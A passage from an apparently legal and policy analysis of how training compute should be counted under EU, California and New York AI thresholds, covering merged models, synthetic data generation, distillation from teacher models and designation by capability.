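Each model discussed so far has a single line of ancestors, but developers also combine models. They can average the weights from several checkpoints of one run, which often makes a model generalise better, or merge models trained on different data so that the result has some of the abilities of each. Erben and colleagues report that some companies routinely merge parallel branches of a training run.

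The Commission counts the earlier training of merged weights but doesn't explain how to count training that those weights share. Suppose a developer averages five checkpoints from the hypothetical pre-training run, saved after 80%, 85%, 90%, 95% and 100% of the training. Adding up the compute used to reach each checkpoint gives 4.5 × (6 × 10^25), or 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, but the developer performed only 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

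The table compares three ways of counting. The specialists in the second row are models that the developer fine-tuned from the same 6 × 10^25 FLOP base model, using 10^25 FLOP for each.

| Combined model | Add every component's total | Count each operation once | Use the largest component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five checkpoints from one run | 2.7 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 |
| Merger of three specialists | 2.1 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^25 |
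| Merger of two unrelated models (6 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25) | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 |
| Mixture of ten unrelated models with 10^25 each | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25 |

Adding every component's total overstates the compute in the first two rows, because it counts the shared training several times. Erben and colleagues would count shared training once and add the training unique to each component. The Commission's wording allows this, and the Commission very likely meant it.

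Counting each operation once still overstates how much merging improves a model. Erben and colleagues note that merging two independently trained models doesn't double their capability, and they worry that adding their compute could discourage a useful technique. They still recommend adding the unique compute, because merging creates new weights that depend on all of it.

### Mixtures built from existing models

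Erben and colleagues recommend a different rule when a developer combines several finished models into a mixture-of-experts model. They say a regulator should count only the compute of the largest component. A mixture of ten models with 10^25 FLOP each would therefore count as 10^25 FLOP rather than 10^26. It would not cross the EU threshold, which requires more than 10^25 FLOP.

They compare such a mixture to an ensemble, a set of separate models with a system that picks the best model for each question or the best of their answers. They would not add up the compute of an ensemble's models, because no model's weights change and the ensemble rarely does anything that none of its members could do. A mixture likewise mainly uses abilities that its components already had.

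The comparison works for a mixture that a developer assembles without further training, but less well if the developer then trains the parts together, which is the usual reason for starting from existing models. The Frontier Model Forum would count all the compute in that case. Erben and colleagues apply a different rule to models that handle several kinds of input. They would add the two compute totals if a developer trained one model on text and another on images and then fused them. It isn't obvious why the totals should be added when fusing a text model with an image model but not when joining ten text models.

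Counting only the largest component also makes the threshold easier to avoid, as they acknowledge. A developer could combine one large model with many slightly smaller ones and report only the large one. They have seen no evidence of this and would wait for some before acting. Because much can depend on staying below 10^26 operations, it seems better to count each operation once for mixtures as well as mergers. This will sometimes give a weak mixture a high total, but an EU provider can then argue that its model lacks the capabilities the Commission presumes. California has no equivalent procedure, so the case for counting only the largest component is stronger there.

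None of these rules specifies who is responsible for a merged model. Averaging the weights of two models with 500 billion parameters takes about 10^12 operations, which a laptop with enough storage can do in seconds. Someone who downloads two openly released models and merges them may produce a model whose combined training compute is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Under SB 53, that person isn't a frontier developer, because they have used almost no computing power. Under the EU criterion, the answer depends on what counts as compute "used for the modification". If only the averaging counts, the modification is far below a third of the first model's compute. If the second model's 5 × 10^25 FLOP of training also counts, the modification amounts to 83% of the first model's compute, and the person becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk. The Commission surely didn't intend that, but its instruction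 to include the training of combined weights somewhat supports the second reading.

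## Computation used to generate synthetic data

A developer can build on another model without reusing its weights, by training a new model on text that the other model wrote. Erben and colleagues separate three uses of computation in this process: training the generator (the model that writes the text), running it, and training the new model on the result. Every counting rule includes training the new model, and training the generator raises the same questions as training a distillation teacher. The disagreement is about running the generator, which the European Commission counts when the data is private and Erben and colleagues would leave out. The laws of California, New York and Illinois don't mention it.

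Running the generator can take far more computation than training on what it writes. For the hypothetical model, a teacher with a trillion parameters writes 7.5 trillion tokens, which takes 2 × 10^12 × (7.5 × 10^12) = 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer keeps 0.75 trillion of them, and training on those takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (7.5 × 10^11) = 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a sixth as much. If the developer trains once on the kept tokens, generation costs more than training whenever

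(generator's parameters) / (share of tokens kept) > 3 × (new model's parameters).

In the example, the left side is 10^13 and the right side is 1.5 × 10^12.

### What the Commission counts

If a model learns from synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, the European Commission counts the forward passes that generated the data, including those for samples the developer discarded. In its example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The forward passes for all 100 count, because the developer needed all of them to find those 10.

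For the hypothetical model, generating synthetic data adds 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP if every sample counts and 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP if only the kept samples count. Pre-training and reinforcement learning use 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the total is either 1.1 × 10^26 or 9.65 × 10^25 FLOP. Both totals are far above the EU threshold, but only the first is above the American one. For a model that uses a tenth of the computation at every stage, the totals are 1.1 × 10^25 and 9.65 × 10^24 FLOP, so the EU would presume systemic risk only if discarded samples count.

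Counting discarded samples in full exaggerates the benefit of selection. Suppose sample quality follows a bell curve and the developer can grade it perfectly. The best 10% of samples are then on average 1.75 standard deviations better than a typical sample, and the best 1% are 2.67 better. Moving from the best 10% to the best 1% takes ten times as much generation per kept sample, but the gain grows by only about half. Ignoring discarded samples would be worse, because a developer that kept everything would then report the same total as one that generated a hundred times as much and kept only the best 1%.

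The phrase "forward passes" covers processing input as well as generating output. Many synthetic datasets consist of web pages that a model has rephrased, and the model has to process each page before rewriting it. If the hypothetical teacher processed one input token for each token it generated, generation would take 3 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 1.5 × 10^25. A provider that multiplied 2P by the number of tokens in the finished dataset would leave out the computation used for input tokens and discarded samples.

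Discarded samples are harder to distinguish from failed experiments. The Commission exempts experiments in data generation "that fail and whose results are discarded", because only people, not the model, learn from them. Suppose the hypothetical developer tries ten prompts and generates 0.75 trillion tokens with each. If it keeps the best tenth of each batch, all 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP count. If it instead keeps one whole batch, it can call the other nine failed experiments and count only 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, even though it has done the same amount of computation and kept the same amount of text.

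Synthetic-data projects discard a lot of the text they generate. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, an open dataset of almost 80 billion tokens that language models wrote from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. Its developers logged 10,804 GPU-hours of generation over the whole project, but producing the final dataset took only 6,145, so at least 4,659 went into text that isn't in the dataset. The developers describe the work outside the final dataset as exploratory development, which the Commission would presumably exempt, but their records don't show how much of it was experiment rather than ordinary rejected output.

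### When the data is public

Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt because it is hard to tell apart from other public data. That is a good reason to exempt text from a web crawl, since nobody can say which pages a model wrote or how large the model was, but it doesn't justify exempting a dataset labelled as synthetic. SYNTH's developers estimate that the final dataset took about 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP. Anyone who trains on it could add that figure to their total, but they don't have to, because the exemption depends only on whether the data is public.

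A developer could take advantage of this by publishing a dataset just before training on it. For the model a tenth of the size, publishing the kept data would lower the total from 1.1 × 10^25 to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the threshold. This may hold even though the discarded samples would still be private. The Commission reasons that the developer needed every sample to create the selected ones, so the computation behind the discarded samples was also used to generate the published data.

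The Commission could reply that this developer knows exactly which data it generated, so the reason for the exemption doesn't apply. That seems the better result, but the exemption's wording favours the developer. Most companies won't publish data only to lower their compute total, because competitors would get the data for free. A revised exemption could avoid the problem by excluding data that the provider generated and then released.

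### The case for excluding generation

Erben and colleagues would exclude the computation used to generate any reusable synthetic data. A developer can use this data again for other models, as with text written by people, so they see generating it as preparing data and not as training. They add that an auditor who examines a dataset can't easily tell whether it contains synthetic text, or which model wrote it. They also object that the same sentence could have taken very different amounts of computation to produce, because one developer may keep the best of 10 answers and another the best 1%.

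Recital 111 of the AI Act is a serious obstacle to this recommendation because it mentions synthetic data generation, and Erben and colleagues accept that generation should therefore count under the Act. Their objections could still matter if they were good reasons to think nobody could apply the recital in practice, but mostly they are not.

The objection about computation per sample is the weakest. A developer that runs its own generator can calculate the total computation by multiplying twice the generator's parameter count by the number of tokens processed, so it doesn't need a figure for each sample. A stricter filter raises this total only because the developer does more computation.

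Tracing the computation used to generate a dataset is much harder for an outsider who has only the dataset than for the company that generated it. Providers also have to know roughly where their data came from, because the Act requires them to publish a detailed summary of what they trained on. The AI Office's *EU Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* sets out how they must do this. A provider that knows a dataset's origin may still not know how many operations it took to generate, but it knows whom to ask.

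The most persuasive objection to counting this computation is that synthetic data can be reused across models. The recital covers activities intended to enhance the capabilities of "the model", in the singular. A company that generates a general library of text for no particular model can argue that it had no such intention. But a developer that generates data for a planned training run can't make that argument, even if it later finds another use for the data.

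Erben and colleagues also warn against treating companies that generate data differently from those that acquire it. The Commission's rule treats the two alike if the data is private. But it treats public data differently from private data, so two developers could train identical models on identical text and report different compute totals.

American law has no equivalent of recital 111. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*, the January 2025 export rule counted later training such as fine-tuning but excluded "the collection and curation of the input training data". Filtering synthetic samples looks like curation, but generating them is neither collection nor curation in the ordinary sense. SB 53 also has no such exclusion. The export rule is therefore only slight support for the view that California leaves generation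 out, though it shows that American regulators had separated preparing data from training before California legislated.

### How much synthetic data developers generate

One of the largest disclosed synthetic-data projects supplied training data for Trinity Large, a language model from Arcee. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic data, of which about 6.5 trillion were rephrased web text. Arcee trained the model on 17 trillion tokens drawn from a mix of 20 trillion. If the mix included all the synthetic data, about 40% of the mix was synthetic.

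A token count doesn't show how much computation was used to generate the tokens, because the generating models differ so much in size. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compares the computation reported for four datasets. The table uses the paper's figures except for SYNTH, where it uses the 6,145 GPU-hours the dataset's developers later reported instead of the paper's figure of about 4,000.

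| Dataset | Generator | Tokens | H100 GPU-hours | Tokens per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmopedia | Mixtral 8x7B | 25 billion | over 10,000 | under 2.5 million |
| SYNTH | Several fine-tuned models | 80 billion | 6,145 | 13 million |
| REWIRE | Llama 3.3 70B | 400 billion | about 352,000 | 1.1 million |
| FinePhrase | SmolLM2 1.7B | 486 billion | about 14,700 | 33 million |

By the 2PD formula, generating REWIRE's tokens took 2 × (7 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^11) = 5.6 × 10^22 FLOP, and generating FinePhrase's took about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP. Even with the computation for processing input tokens included, each total is probably around 1% of the EU threshold or less.

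Larger generators may not produce better data, at least for rephrasing. Niklaus and colleagues had generators with between 270 million and 27 billion parameters rewrite web pages as maths problems, then trained models of four sizes on the results. The largest of these models, with 6.2 billion parameters, had an average benchmark score of 14.39 with data from the smallest generator, 16.85 with data from a 1-billion-parameter generator and 17.06 with data from a 12-billion-parameter one. It scored lower with data from the 27-billion-parameter generator than with data from the 1-billion-parameter one. A more complicated prompt did work better with a 4-billion-parameter generator. The trained models were all small and were trained on only 21 billion tokens, so the result may not hold for frontier models.

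Trinity Large's data came from DatologyAI, which built on a rephrasing method called BeyondWeb. According to *It's All Training*, tests of that method found diminishing returns from generators above about 3 billion parameters. If DatologyAI used generators of that size, writing 8 trillion tokens took about 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. A 70-billion-parameter generator would have needed 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and the hypothetical teacher would have needed 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Depending on the generator, the computation used to write the same amount of text could therefore equal half a percent of the EU threshold or exceed the threshold by itself.

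Generating synthetic data can take a large share of the computation for a small model. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that its data pipeline, including training the generator, used 26.7% of all GPU-hours for a model with 400 million parameters and 19.2% for one with 1.1 billion. The share tends to fall as the model being trained gets larger, unless the generator does too.

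The hypothetical model, with its trillion-parameter teacher and 90% rejection rate, is at the high end of computation use. Its assumptions are more plausible for hard reasoning problems than for rephrased web pages, because a small model can't solve such problems and most attempts fail. *It's All Training* notes that many frontier laboratories now make their own datasets with state-of-the-art models, partly to supply examples of reasoning, but that none of these datasets are public. According to *BeyondWeb* (2025), OpenAI has described synthetic data as a key innovation in GPT-5's development, but that description doesn't indicate how much computation it took. The disclosed figures suggest that generation seldom matters near the thresholds, but they come from the projects least likely to have used a lot of computation for it.

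### Data from another company

Arcee didn't generate Trinity Large's synthetic data itself. The computation should still count under the EU rules, because the Commission includes the forward passes used to generate private data, regardless of whose computers ran them. A customer in Arcee's position can require its supplier to report the number of operations.

The computation is harder to estimate when a developer buys text through another company's public interface, because the developer knows how many tokens it received but usually not the size of the model that generated them. Generating 7.5 trillion tokens would take 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP with a model that has 100 billion active parameters, and 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP with one that has a trillion. The seller may also have generated several answers and returned only one. Erben and colleagues point out that a developer can't measure hardware it has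 no access to, citing UltraFeedback, a preference dataset built with 17 models, many of them closed.

SYNTH's developers made 81,264 calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for examples to train their generators, but left these calls out of their GPU-hours. The calls produced 133 million tokens. Even if Gemini had a trillion active parameters, generating those tokens would have taken only 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP, about 6% of the computation estimated for the final dataset.

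For larger purchases, a provider has to estimate the computation. The Commission accepts a total if the provider believes it is accurate to within 30% and documents its assumptions. On a total of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, that margin is 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the computation used for generation in the example. A rough guess at the generator's size is therefore good enough in that case, although the margin doesn't allow a provider to leave out computation it knows about.

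### One dataset, five models

Suppose the hypothetical developer trains five models of the same size on the same synthetic data. It could add the full 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to each model, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26 each. It could divide the computation equally, adding 3 × 10^24 to each model for a total of 9.8 × 10^25, just below the American threshold. Or it could assign all of the computation to the first model.

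SYNTH's developers divided the 6,145 GPU-hours equally among the four models in their paper, which gives each model 1,536. That is more than the 843 GPU-hours spent pre-training their main model, which has 600 million parameters. The smallest model gets the same share, although it trained for only about 176 GPU-hours. The developers point out that each model's share shrinks whenever someone trains another model on the data.

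That method is reasonable for reporting how much computation a research project used, but it would work badly for a legal threshold. A model's total would fall after its release if the developer trained more models on the same data, so a company could lower the total of its largest model by training a few tiny ones.

Adding the full amount to every model is better. This follows from the Commission's general rule, because the data contributed to the capabilities of all five. The Commission's treatment of reused weights has the same effect, since the total for each model built from a shared base includes all of the base's training compute. The five totals would together include 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP of generation, although the developer performed only 1.5 × 10^25. This does no harm as long as regulators compare each model with the threshold separately.

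The treatment of leftover synthetic data is less clear. Trinity Large trained on 17 of the 20 trillion tokens in its mix, so some of the synthetic text probably went unused. The Commission counts the computation used to generate discarded data, but it doesn't explain whether text that a developer saves for a later model counts as discarded.

### Old conversations with users

The hypothetical model uses 10^26 FLOP to answer users in its first 100 days. Suppose the developer later picks the best 1% of those conversations and trains a new version on them. The answers are private, model-written text, so they fit the Commission's description of synthetic data. If the other 99% count as discarded samples, the new version's training-compute total rises by 10^26 FLOP, which almost doubles it. Counting only the selected conversations would add 10^24 FLOP.

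Neither figure seems right. The developer performed this computation to serve customers, and would have done so even without training on the results. Recital 111 doesn't cover these answers, because its coverage depends on the developer's intention. The general rule in the Commission's guidelines is less helpful, because it depends on whether computation contributed to capabilities, not on why the developer performed it. The recital should prevail, since the guidelines only interpret the Act, and the developer should count none of the computation used to generate the original answers.

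The result changes if the developer uses its service to produce training data. Some developers occasionally generate two answers to a request and ask the user to choose between them. The second answer is mainly there for the developer to learn from the choice, so its computation should count. If the hypothetical service did this for one request in twenty, the second answers would take about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer would need to log them separately from the start.

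## Distillation and the computation behind the teacher

Training the hypothetical teacher, which has a trillion active parameters, on 50 trillion tokens took 6 × 10^12 × (5 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^26 FLOP. This is three times the American threshold and five times the computation used to pre-train the student. If a student's total included its teacher's training, every student of this teacher would exceed 10^26 FLOP, however small the student was.

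No official text counts the teacher's training this way, although at least one law firm has told readers that the EU guidelines do. New York tried a different approach with a clause that directly covered models distilled from frontier models, but then removed it.

### How a student learns from a teacher

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss

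L = −Σ q(v) × log p(v),

where the sum covers every token v in the vocabulary, p(v) is the model's probability for that token and q(v) is the target. In ordinary training, the target is 1 for the token that actually follows and 0 for all others. In distillation from probabilities, the target is the teacher's whole list. The correction to the student's score for each token is proportional to q(v) − p(v).

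Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and treat each city's name as one token:

| Next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Correction from the teacher's probabilities | Correction from one sentence that continues "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.50 | 0.90 | +0.40 | +0.50 |
| Sydney | 0.40 | 0.06 | −0.34 | −0.40 |
| Melbourne | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
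| All others | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The single sentence pushes every wrong answer towards zero. The teacher's list also shows which wrong answers are plausible.

A student can instead learn from text that the teacher wrote. The teacher would continue with "Canberra" about 90 times in 100 and with "Sydney" about 6 times, so the corrections average out to the same values, but only over many samples. Learning from text is therefore noisier than learning from probabilities, but it requires much less access. Anyone who can buy answers can train on them, while getting the full list of probabilities usually requires running the teacher.

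Either way, the student benefits from computation that it doesn't have to repeat. For example, it can train on a correct solution that the teacher found only after 1,000 attempts. Thresholds rely on a link between compute and capability that comes from models trained on ordinary text, so a student with a good teacher can be more capable than its own training compute suggests.

### What students gain and what they miss

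Small models provide the clearest figures. Erben and colleagues report that a model once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Fine-tuning on good synthetic data brought the 1.3-billion-parameter model described earlier to 68%, and models with 125 million parameters to 63%. The smallest models are about 270 times smaller than the 34-billion-parameter ones and use correspondingly less compute per token. The 1.3-billion-parameter model scored only five points higher than the smallest ones, so the training data seems to have mattered more than the size of the student.

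These results date from 2023 and cover one narrow skill. Erben and colleagues caution that small models seem to lack the flexibility to reason across subjects, and they cite a 2025 study that found reasoning improved on a broader range of tests at around 1.6 billion parameters. A student model can apparently copy a skill from its teacher without acquiring the general ability behind it.

Rephrasing experiments by Niklaus and colleagues showed that a stronger teacher doesn't always help. A larger teacher probably matters more for hard reasoning than for rephrasing, but its training compute is still a poor guide to how much its student gains.

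The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) warns that distilled models may inherit a frontier model's capabilities without its safety guardrails. This can happen when a developer collects only answers to maths and coding questions, because the training data then contains no examples of the teacher refusing a dangerous request.

Public evidence about distillation in the largest recent models is indirect. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports on a joint British and American government evaluation of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, during a dispute over distillation of American models. The evaluators found that K3's cyber capabilities were significantly below those of other frontier models. This is weak evidence about distillation, because the shortfall could have come from anything in K3's training.

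### Three ways to count the teacher

A counting rule can exclude the teacher, include only the forward passes it runs for the student, or include the teacher's training as well. If a teacher with T parameters supplies probabilities for all D tokens that a student with S parameters trains on, its forward passes take 2 × T × D operations and the student's training takes 6 × S × D. The teacher's passes take more computation than the student's training when the teacher has more than three times as many parameters.

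The table shows how each rule applies to three students of the trillion-parameter teacher. The first two learn from the teacher's output probabilities, and the third, the hypothetical model, learns from text the teacher generates.

| Student | Ignore the teacher (FLOP) | Count its forward passes | Count its training too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10^22 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 3.0 × 10^26 |
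| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^26 |
| Hypothetical model, 500 billion parameters | 9.5 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^26 |

Counting the forward passes puts the 70-billion-parameter student over the EU threshold and the hypothetical model over the American one. Counting the teacher's training puts all three models over both thresholds. The developer used about 2,000 times as much compute on the largest student as on the smallest, but all three totals are then almost equal because most of each comes from training the teacher.

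Counting the teacher's training has a much smaller effect when the teacher was made from the same base model with little additional compute. Counting the training of R1-Zero, which helped write examples for DeepSeek's R1, would triple R1's post-training compute but raise the total, including the base model V3, by less than 4%.

For a frozen teacher, whose weights don't change while the student learns, Erben and colleagues would count only forward passes. They leave out the generation of reusable text but include the probabilities a teacher supplies, because they regard these as specific to the student's current state.

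That distinction is doubtful when the text is fixed. The teacher's probabilities for a web page are the same whichever student learns from them, so a developer could store them and reuse them for any student with the same vocabulary. The main obstacle is storage. A list of 100,000 probabilities at two bytes each takes 200 kilobytes per token, or 200 petabytes for a trillion tokens. The distinction works better when the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for it, since the text changes as the student improves. Erben and colleagues list the attribution of compute in distillation among their open questions.

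### What the EU guidelines exclude

The European Commission comes closest to the second rule, because for parent models it excludes only the computation used to train them. Under its general rule, the Commission still counts the teacher's forward passes unless they generated publicly accessible data.

Technology's Legal Edge, a blog by the law firm DLA Piper, says that anyone who distils or quantises a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP must take into account the FLOP used to create the original. The official text shows that this is wrong for distillation. It is right for quantisation, which stores a model's existing weights at lower precision, because the Commission counts the earlier training of reused weights. The confusion may have begun because the guidelines mention distillation and quantisation together when discussing a model's lifecycle.

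Some students do reuse the teacher's weights, as when a developer removes layers from the teacher and trains what remains on the full teacher's probabilities. The Commission's instruction on reused weights would count all 3 × 10^26 FLOP of the teacher's training, while its exclusion for parent models would leave it out. The instruction should probably prevail, because this student's initial weights already contain part of what the teacher learned. Two students of the same size and ability could then have totals that differ by a factor of a hundred, depending on whether they started with random weights or weights kept from the teacher.

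The exclusion has the same awkward wording as the one for auxiliary models, since it applies even if the parent is the model itself. Read literally, it could let a developer who trains a model on its own earlier answers leave that model's pre-training out of the total.

### A student as a later stage of its teacher

If a student is legally the same model as its teacher, the provider might owe the same duties for it without counting any of the teacher's computation. The Commission's broad view of a model's lifecycle might allow this. On this reading, a student made by the provider of a model with systemic risk is a later stage of that model and has the same classification.

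The Commission, however, describes the large pre-training run that begins a model's lifecycle as the foundational run that builds its general capabilities. A student that starts from random weights and trains on trillions of tokens has had its own such run. It would be strange to call the student a stage in the teacher's development when it doesn't contain the teacher's weights. The exclusion for parent models would also have little effect on a provider's own students if each automatically took on the teacher's status.

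The pre-training run seems the best place to draw the line. A trimmed copy of the teacher that has only a short round of distillation fits the lifecycle idea because it has no pre-training run of its own, but a student trained from scratch doesn't fit, even if the provider sells it as a "mini" version under the same brand name. DLA Piper's conclusion that smaller variants remain general-purpose models may therefore be correct for trimmed copies, but its summary is wrong about whose training a provider has to count when it distils a new model.

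The lifecycle reading can't cover a student model that another company makes, because the Commission has separate rules for outside modifiers. Treating distillation as a modification of the teacher wouldn't help much either. The other company changes none of the teacher's weights, and its computation would usually be far below a third of the teacher's. If it counted as a modifier, it would therefore escape duties that it might have as the developer of a new model.

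### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislators wrote a rule specifically for student models. An early version of the RAISE Act, published as Senate bill 6953-A, defined a frontier model to include any model made by applying "knowledge distillation" to a frontier model, regardless of cost. The next version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), limited this to student models with a compute cost above $5 million. Governor Hochul signed this second version in December 2025, as shown by the later amendment, which identifies the article it repeals by this version's bill number.

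The signed Act defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". The teacher had to qualify as a frontier model through its own training, with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute cost, so a model distilled from a student was not covered. The definition also excluded a student as large as its teacher and one that learned only by reinforcement learning with the teacher as grader. Someone would have had to test both models to know whether their capabilities were similar.

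At Heim and Koessler's estimated price, $5 million pays for about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Training the 70-billion-parameter student in the table would cost about $4.4 million, just under the $5 million threshold. But the Act defined compute cost as the cost of compute "used in the final training run". If the teacher supplied probabilities during that run, its forward passes arguably counted too, bringing the cost to about $25 million. A developer that stored the teacher's answers in advance had a better argument for excluding the cost of generating them.

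The clause covered fewer developers than it appeared to, because the Act's duties applied only to large developers, defined as those that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling one frontier model would have made a frontier model but owed no duties for it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* lists spending $5 million on distillation among the criteria for being a large developer, which could easily mislead such a company. In practice, the clause mattered mostly for companies that had already trained a frontier model and then released smaller models distilled from it.

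Legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, and the second chamber passed it on 11 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate as the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, doesn't mention distillation. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendment removed the distillation clause. *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, an earlier summary by Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, still includes the clause, but they were working from reports of the negotiations before the amendment's text was available.

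Nobody seems to have publicly explained why this clause specifically was dropped. Hochul's memo on signing the original Act, which Davis Wright Tremaine quotes, discusses published frameworks, incident reports and a new state office, but not distillation. The amendment's legislative findings don't explain the change either. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the governor reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law, and the compromise replaced much of it. The clause was probably dropped because California had nothing like it, so its removal is poor evidence that a rule for student models can't work.

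Legislators had a way to cover student models and gave it up, which is better evidence of what New York's current law means. A court is therefore unlikely to read "original training run" as including the teacher's training. Davis Wright Tremaine also notes that companies that only build on other developers' models, including through a paid interface, are not frontier developers. A company that distils does train a model of its own, but it becomes a frontier developer only if it uses more than 10^26 operations itself.

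This leaves a gap for developers that train a very large teacher, keep it for internal use and release only its students. New York and California require transparency reports only on release, and a student trained with less than 10^26 operations isn't a frontier model, so the public would get no report on the model that people use. A regulator could argue that the student is a substantially modified version of the teacher, but that argument is strained because the student has a separate set of weights. If the developer is large enough, New York's office would still receive regular summaries of the risks from using the teacher internally.

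### Double counting, hidden teachers and small developers

If regulators counted the teacher's training toward each student model, they would count the same computation many times. This is one objection to counting it, but the repetition would do no more harm than adding the computation behind a shared synthetic dataset to every model trained on it.

The more serious problem is deciding how much of the teacher's compute to attribute to the student. A developer that copies weights starts with everything the teacher learned, but one that buys a thousand answers gets very little of it. A simple rule would add the full 3 × 10^26 FLOP to both developers' totals. It would also add that amount for a developer whose web data happened to contain some of the teacher's answers, and most large collections of web text probably now include some model-written pages. A regulator could instead scale the teacher's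 training compute by the share of the student's training tokens that the teacher generated. For the hypothetical model, that share is 0.75 trillion out of 20 trillion, or 3.75%, which would add 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. But a small number of worked solutions late in training can matter more than trillions of rephrased pages, so the scaled figure would be precise but a poor measure of the teacher's contribution.

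Developers may also not know how their teacher model was trained, or may not admit to having one. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, reports that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic have told a congressional committee that they detected adversarial distillation, in which outsiders train on a model's answers against its developer's wishes. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) recounts that the same committee advanced a bill in April 2026 to list and sanction those responsible, and that the White House issued a memorandum on foreign distillation the next day. OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial interest in the outcome, and their claims that distillation occurred don't show how much any student model gained from it.

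The memorandum also accepts that distillation has legitimate uses, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks distillation as the companies describe it is very unlikely to support a trade-secret claim under current law, though it often breaches a model's terms of service. The Center for Data Innovation supports legislation but objects that the bill relies too heavily on such breaches to define model extraction. Whether the distillation was permitted doesn't matter for a compute threshold, because permission doesn't affect how capable the student model is.

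A company that conceals its teacher will leave the teacher's computation out under any rule. For the student with 8 billion parameters, this omits 2 × 10^24 FLOP if only forward passes count, compared with 3 × 10^26 if the teacher's training counts. A regulator could assign a default figure to unknown teachers, as the Commission does for modifiers that don't know the original model's total. But with a default of 10^25, every student of an unknown teacher would exceed the EU threshold as soon as it did any training of its own.

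Small developers would bear most of the burden of a rule that counted the teacher's training. Training the 8-billion-parameter student costs about $34,000 at Heim and Koessler's price, excluding the teacher's passes. Under such a rule, the EU would presume that this student posed systemic risk, and a university group that trained it would take on all the resulting duties unless it rebutted the presumption. New York's $5 million minimum avoided this, and any future rule for students could include a similar minimum. It would miss dangerous students that are cheap to train, but large-scale distillation still requires a lot of hardware. IAPS points out that access to advanced chips lets distillers collect more outputs and make more use of them, which is a reason to keep the student's own compute as the first filter.

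### Designation by capability

If a student model's training-compute total is too low to reflect what it can do, a regulator can assess its capabilities directly. Under Article 51(1)(b) of the AI Act, the Commission can classify a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, whatever its training compute. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It uses criteria in an annex to the Act, which include benchmark performance and how widely people use the model.

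The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new and detailed reasons. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand information and evaluate models, so it no longer depends on what a provider chooses to publish.

Designation avoids most of the problems with counting computation for student models. The Commission doesn't need to know which model was the teacher or how to divide its computation, and it can choose not to designate harmless students. Erben and colleagues argue that the compute threshold needn't be perfect because the Commission can also designate models. In its comments on a draft California policy report, LawAI similarly recommends thresholds as an initial filter, complemented by capability evaluations.

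The Commission has to find a student model before it can designate it. The guidelines base the duty to notify on compute, so a provider below the threshold doesn't have to report the model, which may be in wide use before anyone tests it. If the provider released the weights, the Commission can't recall the copies other people have already downloaded by designating the model.

The comparison with the most advanced models is also a problem because the Commission expects that standard to rise as models improve. A student somewhat weaker than its frontier teacher may never meet it, even if the student's abilities would have justified classification a year earlier. The Commission could still rely on the student's impact if it has many users, but that doesn't help with a dangerous model that only a few people use.

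A separate rule for students could fill part of this gap. The AI Act lets the Commission add benchmarks and indicators through delegated acts, which are binding without a new law. The Commission might be able to use that power to make providers report any student trained mainly on the outputs of a model with systemic risk, above a minimum cost like New York's. It would then know which students to test, without adding the teacher's 3 × 10^26 FLOP to anyone's total. California and New York have no power to designate a model by its capabilities, so their legislators would have to pass a new definition. New York's office can recommend one in its annual reports, the first of which is due in 2028.

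## Estimating and checking a total

Whichever counting rule applies, developers estimate the total from the hardware they used or from the model's architecture. According to Erben and colleagues, the two methods usually agree to within a factor of two. That isn't accurate enough to decide which side of a threshold the hypothetical model is on.

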